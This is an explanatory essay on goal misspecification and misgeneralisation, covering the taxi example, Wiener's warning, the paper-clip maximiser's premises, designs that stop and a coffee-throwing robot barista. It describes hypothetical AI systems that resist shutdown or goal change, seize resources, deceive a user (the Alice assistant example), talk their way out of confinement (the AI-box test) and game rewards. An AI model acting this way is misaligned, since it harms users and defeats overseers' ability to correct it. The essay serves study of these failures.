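# The paper-clip maximiser, the coffee-throwing barista and other thought experiments on goals that miss what people meant

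## Specified goals, intended goals and the stories told before AI

Several of the best-known thought experiments in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, share one plot. People give a machine an exact goal, the machine achieves it as stated, and the people end up worse off than if they had given it no goal. In the most famous version, a machine far cleverer than any person is told to make paper clips. The plot is much older than computers, and it can start with an ordinary request.

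A family gets into a taxi and asks the driver to take them to the airport as quickly as possible. They don't mention speed limits or pedestrians, or say that the suitcases should come too, that everyone would like to arrive unhurt, or that the flight can wait if one of the children starts choking. They couldn't list every such condition, but a human driver fills in what they leave out without noticing. Summers Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who imagined giving this order to a self-driving car and asked whether it would set off at 125 miles an hour. According to Summers Stay, everyday language relies on a large shared background. Some of it is inborn, like the need for air and safety, and some of it people learn over a lifetime, like property rights and sarcasm.

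The *intended goal* is everything the family wants from the journey, including what they would not think to say. The *specified goal* is the target the system receives, which can be an instruction, a score or a reward. Here it is to arrive in the shortest time. Travel time is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. An *objective function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as it can. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the available action with the highest expected score, and no score is high enough to make it stop. An action's expected score is the sum of its possible outcomes' scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

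Suppose the airport is 30 miles away and the objective function is minus the number of minutes the trip takes. At 60 miles an hour, the trip takes 30 minutes and scores −30. At 125, it takes 14.4 minutes, but suppose there is also a one in a hundred chance of a crash, in which case the family reaches the airport five hours after setting out. The objective function includes the time lost in a crash but not any injuries, so the expected score at 125 is −(0.99 × 14.4 + 0.01 × 300), or about −17.3. The maximiser would therefore choose the faster drive unless the chance of a crash exceeded roughly 5.5 per cent.

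That is a case of *misspecification*, a difference between the specified and the intended goal that changes which action scores best. Every specified goal leaves something out, but the omission usually does no harm. If the car cannot go faster than 60, the drive that scores best under the time-only rule is also the one the family wants. With a bigger engine, the same instruction becomes misspecified, even though its wording hasn't changed.

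The family or the engineers could write a longer rule, and it would help. A penalty for speeding and a very large one for injuries would fix this example. But in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the task to drafting a law without loopholes, and argue that a foolproof rule might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, on the grounds that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases implicit. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), even when a system serves one person with fixed, well-defined preferences, small errors of specification can produce unacceptable results if it optimises rigidly for the literal wording.

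None of this makes the problem hopeless. Bengio and colleagues point out that aviation has no complete guarantee of safety and instead relies on a standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They add that nobody can yet estimate such a rate for AI.

### Written down wrongly, or learned wrongly

Developers train a modern AI system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it towards whatever scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This allows a second kind of mistake, which can occur even when the specified goal is exactly right.

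Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known small demonstration in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, rewarding it if and only if it got the coin. In training, the coin sat at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It had acquired a *misgeneralised goal*, one that fits the training cases but differs from the goal the trainers specified. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that this failure can happen even with a perfectly specified reward.

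In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, so following the partner worked very well. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues count that second result as a breakdown of ability. They reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goal, which can do much more damage than incoherent behaviour.

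The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In another of their games, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when they could have been gathering apples. The reward did not need rewriting, since it already gave points for apples and none for shields. Training on games of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches with no monsters, fixed the problem.

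Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the blueprint they build from, and the behaviour that results. The fault is misspecification if the blueprint doesn't match what the designers want, and misgeneralisation if the behaviour doesn't match the blueprint. The word "underspecified" is used in two senses here. Bengio and colleagues apply it to instructions that leave things out, so they treat it as a common source of misspecification. Shah and colleagues apply it to training data that several different goals would fit equally well, so they class the problem as misgeneralisation. A single system can have both faults, and either is enough to give it a goal nobody wanted.

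### Goodhart's law

People knew that proxies could fail as targets long before they trained machines on them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a case before the law had its name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. While the owner makes bottles in order to sell them, output is a decent sign of how the business is doing, because high output usually means many customers. Once output becomes the target, the factory can raise it without any customers. The owner goes bankrupt with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

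### Midas, the apprentice and the paw

In many folktales, a power grants a request to the letter and thwarts the person who made it. Summers Stay lists genies, golems, wish-granting fishes, bargains with the Devil, and Tithonus, whom Zeus gave immortality without eternal youth. Writers on AI return most often to three tales, which are less alike than people usually assume.

In the Greek myth, the god Dionysus offers King Midas a wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His food turns to gold, and in many modern retellings so does his daughter. The wish itself was wrong, so carrying it out more skilfully would not have saved him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the name "King Midas problem" for a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, reports Russell's proposed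 solution, which is to treat a request as evidence of what a person wants and not as the truth about it. Russell's ideal robot would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food and his family.

In a story that goes back to the second century AD, a sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water for him while his master is away. He cannot stop it, and he is close to drowning when the master returns. His wish for water was reasonable, but he didn't tell the broom how much was enough.

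In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on an enchanted paw for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as compensation. The wish is modest and has a clear limit, but it doesn't exclude harmful ways of getting the money. To exclude them in advance, the man would have needed to list every unacceptable way of coming into £200, which is the same difficulty the taxi passengers face.

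The harm in Jacobs's story is partly intended, since the holy man who enchanted the paw meant it to bring sorrow to people who meddle with fate. The AI versions don't require ill will. A taxi told only to minimise travel time could endanger pedestrians without being hostile to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes as a starting point that a system can do dangerous things without being conscious or hostile.

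None of the old tales involves learning. Magic carries out the words exactly as spoken, so the stories illustrate misspecification well but misgeneralised goals badly, although people often use them for both. Shah and colleagues made up a better story for misgeneralised goals. An assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. Her instructions contain no loophole, but the assistant has learned to get her into restaurants, so it urges her to go to one and persuades her by falsely claiming that a vaccinated person can't catch the disease.

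### Wiener's warning

Wiener retold the stories of the apprentice and the paw in the journal *Science* on 6 May 1960, in an article adapted from a lecture of the previous December. He was arguing against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was the draughts (checkers) programs of the time. These programs reviewed past games to adjust the weight they gave to various features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them.

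Wiener granted that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build. But a machine that acts much faster than its owners can finish the job long before they work out what it was doing, and by then criticism is too late to prevent anything. He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's books for the right spell. An off switch is not enough if its owner lacks the information to know when to press it. Wiener compared this position to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

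Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns to conduct nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but led to the nation's destruction. The warning that later writers on AI quote comes further on in the article, straight after the tales of literal-minded magic. Wiener expected disasters like those in the tales wherever two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, and poor results whenever they communicate incompletely about that purpose. He wrote that when people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

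Wiener's warning applies when a badly specified purpose is combined with speed and irreversibility. If the bottle manufacturer visits his warehouse every Friday, he loses only a week's bottles to a badly chosen target. Wiener's phrasing also implies that a purpose stays the same once people have put it into a machine. That was reasonable for the draughts programs, which learned better ways to win while the goal of winning stayed fixed. He did not describe a case like the agent that ran past the coin.

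### What the stories can establish

A thought experiment of this kind is an argument whose premises are told as a story. The taxi example assumes a score that counts only minutes, a system that maximises it, a car that can reach 125 miles an hour, and nobody on hand to take the wheel. If all of that holds, the dangerous drive follows. The example shows that a harmless-sounding request can lead to harmful behaviour and that a machine can hurt its owners without turning against them, which many people would not have guessed.

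But the arithmetic would be just as valid if nobody ever built such a taxi. It cannot show that a real system will be a maximiser, or that a system able to understand the family's request would fail to honour it. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their laboratory examples to display the failure, so the examples prove that it can happen but reveal little about how often it will. Sienicki and Sienicki add that when an argument runs from a faulty goal to a catastrophe, evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. Each assumption needs its own evidence from the behaviour of actual systems.

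## The paper-clip maximiser

The paper-clip thought experiment needs many more assumptions than the taxi one, but its best-known source spends only two sentences on it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asks what would happen if people built a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

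Bostrom first mentions paper clips in a list of ways in which such a machine would differ from earlier technology. He writes that its motives need not resemble ours, and that its only goal could well be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paper clips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. He doesn't say who would build such a machine or why, since his point here only requires a goal that nobody would think wise.

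Bostrom returns to paper clips a few pages later, in a passage about risk. This time a well-meaning team of programmers building a superintelligence "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and its top goal ends up being to make paper clips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paper-clip factories. Bostrom adds that a subtler mistake could produce a false utopia, a world that people might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

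The example illustrates both which minds are possible, through the arbitrary goal, and how people might build a bad one by accident, through the programmers' mistake. Popular retellings usually keep only the mistake and leave out Bostrom's conclusion that people should develop superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, partly because it could protect them from other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

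### Who thought of it

Most people credit Bostrom with creating the thought experiment. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, and *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of him, both do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thinks the idea was probably his own. In MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Harris asks whether it started with Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky replies, but he allows that it could still be Bostrom.

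The oldest known public mention seems to be a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform humanity. He described the hostile AIs he had in mind as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that this seems stupid to people only because they bring their whole moral outlook to it. Bostrom appears to have presented his paper later that year, at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August.

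That gives Yudkowsky a lead of four and a half months. But Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, but neither for the paper clips. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he reportedly offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

The two men may also have come up with the idea together. An old version of *paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's online encyclopedia, traced it to conversations between them around 2003. An editor later changed the credit to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. The dispute matters mainly because Yudkowsky later said most people had taken the wrong lesson from the story.

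### The argument in five premises

Neither of the 2003 texts sets out the complete argument, which has five premises when pieced together from those texts and later ones. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

1. An agent's only final goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, with no upper limit.
2. An agent can be extremely intelligent and still have that goal. This follows from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
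3. The goal gives the agent reason to gather resources, stay switched on and keep its goal unchanged. This follows from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means.
4. The agent is capable enough to obtain those means even if people object.
5. Nobody stops or corrects it in time.

If all five hold, the agent turns everything it can reach into paper clips or equipment for making them, and people lose what they need to live.

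In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky states the first premise precisely. The agent's score is the number of paper clips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent can be an imperfect reasoner, as long as it prefers, of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to lead to more paper clips.

Having no upper limit on its score makes the agent reckless as well as greedy. Suppose it could either run an ordinary factory and be sure of making a trillion clips, or try to seize the whole planet, with one chance in a trillion of succeeding and no clips if it fails. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁷ grams and a paper clip about one gram, so if all that matter were usable, the attempt would have an expected yield of 6 × 10¹⁵ clips. That is 6,000 times what the factory would make, so the maximiser would choose the attempt.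 If its score instead stopped rising at a trillion clips, the factory would earn the maximum score, while the attempt's expected score would be about a trillionth of that. The agent might also reject the attempt if it had other final goals, such as obeying its owners or not hurting anyone.

#### Clever and still making paper clips

Many people find the second premise the hardest to accept, because they can't see why anything so intelligent would want anything so pointless. Yudkowsky's argument in the MIRI transcript begins with a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paper clip it makes. People could work out how to make a great many. They would still grow food and do research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer clips, and they would defend themselves against an alien attack for the same reason.

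None of that planning requires anyone to love paper clips. The planners only have to work out which policy leads to the most paper clips, which is a factual question. Yudkowsky says a machine that keeps answering this question and acting on the answer is already a paper-clip maximiser, and could plan as well as the civilisation that did it for money.

This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but not that anyone would build one or that training would produce one. Yudkowsky objects a little to the word "orthogonality", which he thinks Bostrom chose, because he doubts that intelligence and values are independent in human beings. Making a person smarter may well change what they care about. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky argued that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, we could rely on minds far beyond ours to be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom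 replied that he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral.

If the second premise is false, the agent outgrows its goal as it becomes more intelligent, and the danger passes by itself. Harris attributes a related view to the physicist David Deutsch, who expects the AIs people build to be something like their descendants, with values continuous with ours. Some philosophers reject the premise on other grounds. Yudkowsky replies to people who define intelligence to include niceness that a definition can't determine what a machine will do once switched on.

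#### The same means for different ends

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the claim in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. The goal need not be as trivial as making paper clips. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the current version of the encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It might convert all the matter it could get into computers. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising everyone who might get it.

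In 2016 Yudkowsky listed premises to find out which of them the economist Bryan Caplan denied. He explained that a paper-clip maximiser doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms it could use for paper clips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he wasn't sure whether he agreed with the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of the orthogonality thesis because it contained too much jargon.

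Without instrumental convergence, the agent could be highly intelligent and indifferent to people and still leave them alone.

Keeping the goal unchanged belongs on the list because, as Bostrom argues, an agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If it wants X, and changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom uses this argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, just as a true friend doesn't set about becoming someone who wants to hurt you. But by the same reasoning, a superintelligence that starts out with a mistaken goal would keep it.

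Yudkowsky relied on a fixed goal of this kind in an argument with Keith Henson, another member of the SL4 mailing list. Henson suggested that a machine thinking about what paper clips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and then give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) answered in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" The goal of Henson's machine is to keep documents together, but the goal of Yudkowsky's is the clips themselves, so learning more about stationery would only help it make them faster.

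Bostrom and Yudkowsky each attached a condition that retellings tend to leave out. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent with a clearly defined top goal. He doubted that humans have one, but recommended building superintelligence with one. Yudkowsky guessed that Henson had in mind a method such as reinforcement applied to neural networks, which doesn't cleanly separate what a system believes about the world from how it scores outcomes. Developers train today's leading systems partly this way, so the case Yudkowsky set aside in 2004 is now the usual one. Such a system might still protect its goals, but the argument about X and Y isn't enough to show that it would.

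#### Power and the chance to intervene

The fourth premise determines whether a failure is a catastrophe or a nuisance. John Danaher, explaining Bostrom's later work for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), writes that Bostrom also expects plenty of harmless failures. A minor error in a goal becomes catastrophic when the system has a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. A paper-clip maximiser with very limited abilities would only waste some wire.

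Writers usually explain the maximiser's power by an intelligence explosion, in which the agent repeatedly improves its own design and soon becomes far more capable than people. Multicore and colleagues describe another route, in which people hand more and more of the economy over to machines and a system of only moderate general ability might take over the rest with some relatively narrow trick. Yudkowsky has also come to put less weight on self-improvement. In 2018 he cited AlphaZero as a reason to think that an AI could become dangerous before it had rewritten itself. The program became superhuman at the games it trained on without understanding or redesigning itself in any deep way.

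If the fifth premise fails, somebody notices the clips piling up and puts a stop to it, as in the story of the bottle manufacturer who visits his warehouse every Friday. Harris reports that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson takes this view and says he would unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky answers that a machine cleverer than Tyson would not give him a reason to shoot until it was too late. There is a separate thought experiment, with its own mathematics, about whether an off switch would work on a goal-directed machine.

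Yudkowsky once tested a related claim, that people could safely keep such a machine in a sealed computer and talk to it by text. He played the machine over an internet chat program and promised a volunteer $10 if the volunteer had not let him out after a couple of hours. The volunteer later confirmed in a signed email that he had let Yudkowsky out. Bostrom cites this work as preliminary experimental evidence that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out. The test does show that one person who was sure he would never release the machine did so when a human played it. The evidence is weak, though, because the volunteer stood to lose only $10 and the public learned the result but not what Yudkowsky had said.

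### Asking for fewer paper clips

Most people first try to fix the goal by asking for a sensible number of paper clips. Bostrom discusses such fixes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the heading of infrastructure profusion, in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most of the available resources into infrastructure at human expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, reports his claim that even a goal of ten paper clips can lead to this, although an agent that has made ten would seem to have nothing left to do.

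Suppose the goal is to make at least a million paper clips. The agent scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so a billion clips are worth no more than a million. Its expected score is the probability that it has succeeded. After making and counting the clips, it puts that probability at 0.999999. The remaining one in a million covers the chance that the counter is faulty, that some of the clips don't meet the specification, or that its memory of making them is wrong.

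It can now stop, with an expected score of 0.999999, or it can make some spare clips and build a better counter, which raises that to 0.9999999. A person would ignore a gain of 0.0000009, but a maximiser picks the option with the higher expected score. If using steel, electricity and time doesn't lower its score, it carries on. The chance of failure is then one in ten million, and another round of checking could cut it to one in a hundred million. No observation brings it to zero, because any observation could be mistaken. The agent therefore always has something left to gain, and a powerful one could use a great deal of matter in pursuing it.

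The limit capped the number of clips but not the probability of success, which the agent now maximises.

Asking for exactly a million clips removes the reason to make spares and gives the agent more reason to count. If its counter makes one mistake per billion clips, the chance of at least one mistake in a count of a million is about one in a thousand. The agent therefore starts with a success probability of about 0.999, which leaves far more room for improvement than before. It also has to decide what a paper clip is. A doubtful clip does no harm when the goal is at least a million and there are plenty of spares, but when the goal is exactly a million, one bent piece of wire can determine whether the agent succeeds, so it gains by examining that wire without end.

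Asking for about a million paper clips, say anything from 990,000 to 1,010,000, helps because the agent can aim for the middle, where a small miscount or the bent piece of wire no longer matters. But a larger error could still spoil the whole count, such as a sensor that has been sending false readings all along. If the probability of such an error is one in a million, the agent's probability of success is again 0.999999, and it has the same reason to carry on.

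This proves that the agent never has a reason to stop. Whether it also takes over the world depends on which actions reduce its remaining doubt. It might recount a crate of clips forever with a modest set of instruments. To conclude that it takes over the world, we must also assume that controlling more matter, more computers and the people who might interfere always makes it a little more certain. That assumption is plausible for a sufficiently capable agent, but the arithmetic doesn't establish it.

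#### Designs that do stop

A penalty for effort can give the agent a reason to stop checking. If the designers subtract 0.000001 from the score for each further round, the next round lowers the expected score from 0.999999 to 0.9999989, and the agent stops. However, it is hard to decide what to penalise. If the penalty applies only to electricity on the factory's own meter, the agent can avoid it by running its checks on somebody else's computers. A penalty for using up anything people would mind losing would work, but specifying all of those things is the original problem again.

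Another design, a *satisficer*, doesn't maximise. It accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. Once this agent has made its million clips and counted them, doing nothing further is good enough, so it can stop. But covering a continent with clip factories is also good enough, and the rule allows the agent to choose either plan.

The designers could instead round the probabilities. The agent would treat two plans as equally good if their chances of success differ by less than a thousandth, and would do nothing whenever doing nothing is among the best plans. It would then stop after the first reasonably accurate count. This works if the rounding is part of the score itself, because the agent then gains nothing by removing it.

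A less obvious design, called a *quantiliser*, imitates people and improves on them only slightly. It considers the plans that a human factory manager might choose, keeps the best 1 per cent by expected score, and picks one of those at random. Suppose a human manager would choose a disastrous plan one time in a billion. Even if every such plan is among the best 1 per cent, a quantiliser is at most 100 times more likely to choose one, or one time in ten million. A maximiser has no such limit, because if a disastrous plan has the highest score, it chooses that plan every time. The drawback is that a quantiliser will rarely do anything that no human manager would have thought of.

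None of these designs makes it safe to produce the first million clips. An agent that stops at a million could still get them by stripping the wire from a hospital. Similarly, the man with the monkey's paw asked for only a modest sum, and the harm came from how it reached him. The designs do show how much the original story depends on maximisation in the strict sense. It's doubtful that any system trained on examples compares probabilities to the seventh decimal place, and one that ignores such small differences would not behave like Bostrom's maximiser.

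### A goal nobody wrote

In all of these repairs, the agent pursues the goal its designers gave it. Yudkowsky says he never had this situation in mind. In the MIRI transcript, he recalls answering someone who asked what right people have to constrain minds smarter than theirs, since such minds would surely create something worthwhile. He replied that he was worried about an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning an objective function that nobody chose, whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paper clip. The paper clips stood for anything worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective.

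Suppose training leaves a system with an objective function that gives a point for every object matching some pattern, regardless of size. To get the most points from limited matter, the system will make the objects as small as the pattern allows, which is why the shape is tiny. An ordinary paper clip uses a gram of matter to earn one point. If a molecular version weighs a billionth of a billionth of a gram, the same gram earns a billion billion points. Such objects wouldn't hold paper together, and nobody would recognise them as paper clips.

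The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia now calls the agent a *squiggle maximiser* for this reason. Multicore and colleagues explain the change by distinguishing outer alignment failure, which is misspecification, from inner alignment failure, which produces a misgeneralised goal like that of the agent that ran past the coin. Many readers took the paper clips to illustrate an outer failure, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant an inner one.

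The surviving text from 2003 neither confirms nor contradicts him. His March message describes an intelligence devoted to making paper clips but doesn't explain how it came to be that way. The origin of Bostrom's "completely arbitrary" goal is also unexplained. Both men first used the clips to show that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal, and that point holds however the machine acquired the goal. Only Bostrom's later sentence about the programmers' big mistake gives a cause.

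Yudkowsky's version also goes further than the laboratory examples of misgeneralised goals can support, because a squiggle is a goal in which no human could see any point. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained did learn goals that nobody had specified, but those goals were closely related to the right ones, such as following a partner who used to know the way or collecting shields that used to be useful. An observer could easily see where they had come from.

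Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that a learned goal closely related to the intended one is close to it only under the conditions of training. A system that learns to value smiles as a sign of happiness behaves well while it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Multicore and colleagues quote a line of Yudkowsky's from 2008 about a more powerful system "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". Those faces are about as worthless as squiggles, although the goal behind them began as a reasonable guess at what people want. So even a learned goal that isn't random can have a worthless maximum if it diverges from the intended goal as the system gains power and the agent pushes it to the extreme, which brings back the first premise.

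### Whether better wording would help

The best-known version sounds like a tale about a literal-minded genie. In Chen's telling, somebody programs a machine to get as many paper clips as possible. It collects them, makes itself smarter to collect more, then buys and steals them, and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a paper-clip factory. She sums it up as a harmless goal, bad programming and the end of the human race. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the machine's task is to improve the output of a paper-clip factory.

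Critics of the popular version say it teaches the wrong lesson, because it makes the danger look like careless phrasing that careful people could avoid, for example by asking for a thousand clips and adding that the machine must not hurt anyone. Yudkowsky, one of the sharpest of these critics, complained on Twitter in October 2022 that the lesson people draw from the story is false and not valuable. He had told Harris that the staff of a company like Google are not dumb enough to build an AI and tell it to make paper clips, and that only screenwriters need somebody in the story to be stupid.

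One reply is that the comparison to a genie is right, but careful phrasing is hard. The instruction to make about a million clips was careful, and a strict maximiser still had no reason to stop. A rule such as "must not hurt anyone" is hard to write without loopholes, as laws are. On this reading, the popular story is a fair illustration of misspecification, and its only real fault is that the mistake is too easy to spot. Bostrom's false utopia would have been a better example, because the people who wrote that goal would have approved of it. Bostrom also suggested that designers could ask a superintelligence to help work out the intention behind a request, which would make the exact wording matter less.

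Yudkowsky replies that the wording of a request may have no effect on the machine's goal. Suppose training leaves a machine with an unintended liking for paper clips. Its owner asks for ten clips, and it makes far more. He asks for a holiday in Bali, and it makes paper clips. Wording his requests more carefully wouldn't help, because the machine is acting on its liking for paper clips, not looking for loopholes in what he says. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky describes the hard part as getting an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and carry it out in the real world, and until somebody can do that, a perfectly worded goal is of no use.

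The popular lesson is still partly right. Developers do write down what they reward, and a system can learn a badly chosen reward all too well. The genie story prepares people for that mistake, but not for a system that learns the wrong goal in training even though the reward was right.

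## The barista that throws the coffee

A café owner installs a robot barista and rewards it for getting coffee to customers quickly. Carrying a cup across the room takes half a minute and throwing the coffee takes two seconds, so the robot throws it. The story is a teaching example with no established author. Unlike the paper-clip maximiser, it is simple enough to work through completely.

Suppose the robot scores 10 points if coffee reaches a customer and loses 0.1 points for every second since the order. Brewing takes 60 seconds, so the robot loses 6 points before it chooses among four ways to deliver the coffee. Throwing it takes 2 more seconds and scores 3.8. Handing the cup to whoever is standing nearest takes 5 seconds and scores 3.5. Running straight through the queue takes 10 seconds and scores 3.0. Carrying the cup around the queue to the person who ordered it takes 30 seconds and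 scores 1.0, so the only action the owner wanted scores lowest.

Reducing the penalty for time would not stop the robot from throwing the coffee, because the problem is what the score leaves out. If the owner cuts the penalty to 0.01 points a second, throwing scores 9.38 and careful carrying scores 9.10. All four actions earn the same 10 points before the penalty, so the robot picks the fastest one however small the penalty is.

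### Patching the score

The owner sees the first thrown coffee and subtracts 5 points for a spill. The robot starts giving cups to the wrong people, so she subtracts 5 points for that as well. Then it runs into people in the queue, and she subtracts 5 points for collisions too. The table gives the score of each action after each patch, with the best action in bold.

| Action | Original score | Spills penalised | Wrong customers penalised too | Collisions penalised too |
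|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the coffee | **3.8** | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Hand it to the nearest person | 3.5 | **3.5** | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Run through the queue | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.0** | −2.0 |
| Carry it properly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** |

Three patches are enough if the penalties are the right size. With a 1-point penalty for a spill, throwing would score 2.8. The robot would stop throwing at first, because handing the cup to the nearest person scores 3.5, and the patch would seem to have worked. But once the owner had also penalised wrong customers and collisions, the robot would go back to throwing, because carrying would score only 1.0.

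A huge penalty for spills causes a different problem by making the robot too slow. Suppose careful carrying spills one cup in fifty, and the owner subtracts 1,000 points per spill. The expected score for careful carrying falls to 1 − 20, or −19. If the robot creeps across the room for two minutes and spills only one cup in ten thousand, it scores about −8.1, so it creeps and the coffee arrives cold. The owner has to decide how much she minds a spill compared with a wait, which is harder than deciding that she dislikes spills.

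The patches also work only because the list has just four actions on it. Suppose the robot can brew before anyone orders. It fills forty cups at opening time and carries one over whenever a customer asks. Each delivery takes 30 seconds from the order and scores 7.0, which beats everything in the table and breaks none of the new rules. The first customer gets better service than the owner had planned, but by noon the coffee has been standing for hours. DeepMind (2020) places unexpected solutions like this on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and this one can fall at either end depending on how long the cup has stood.

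The owner could keep the list short on purpose. A coffee vending machine, for example, can't throw anything because it has no arm. In 2016, the philosophy blog Conscious Entities suggested doing something similar with office-cleaning robots by lowering expectations and redesigning the job to be more limited and stereotyped. The drawback is that such a robot can't move from one job to another without adjustment. The blog argues that a general-purpose machine would need a human level of understanding to know how people want their office in every circumstance.

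### The vase and the household coffee robot

Two older published examples resemble the barista. One is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They call this a *negative side effect*. The designer writes an objective function that covers only one task, which in effect treats the rest of the environment as unimportant.

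Three years later, the AI company Faculty described a coffee-making household robot in *The dangers of reinforcement learning in the real world* (2019). The robot earns rewards for turning on the machine, inserting the grounds, pouring a cup and delivering it, and receives a small penalty for each second that passes. It runs over pets and breaks glasses on its way because the reward doesn't account for either. In another failure Faculty imagines, the robot finds that switching the coffee maker off and on again earns more than delivering coffee.

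For example, suppose the robot earns 1 point for each of the three preparatory steps and 10 for delivery, and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. If making and delivering a cup takes 90 seconds, the robot scores 13 − 9 = 4. If it can switch the machine off and on again in two seconds, earning the point for switching it on each time, it can do so 45 times in the same 90 seconds and score 45 − 9 = 36 without making any coffee.

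The pets are a side effect, whereas the switching is *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking. Both come from misspecification, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the job got done. The household robot that runs over a cat and the barista that runs through the queue both deliver the coffee. The barista that gives the cup to the nearest person earns its points without serving the customer who ordered, though nobody else is worse off. *Concrete Problems* also has a gaming version of its cleaner, which is told to clean until it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. In *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, a delivery robot throws away all the mail so that none remains undelivered.

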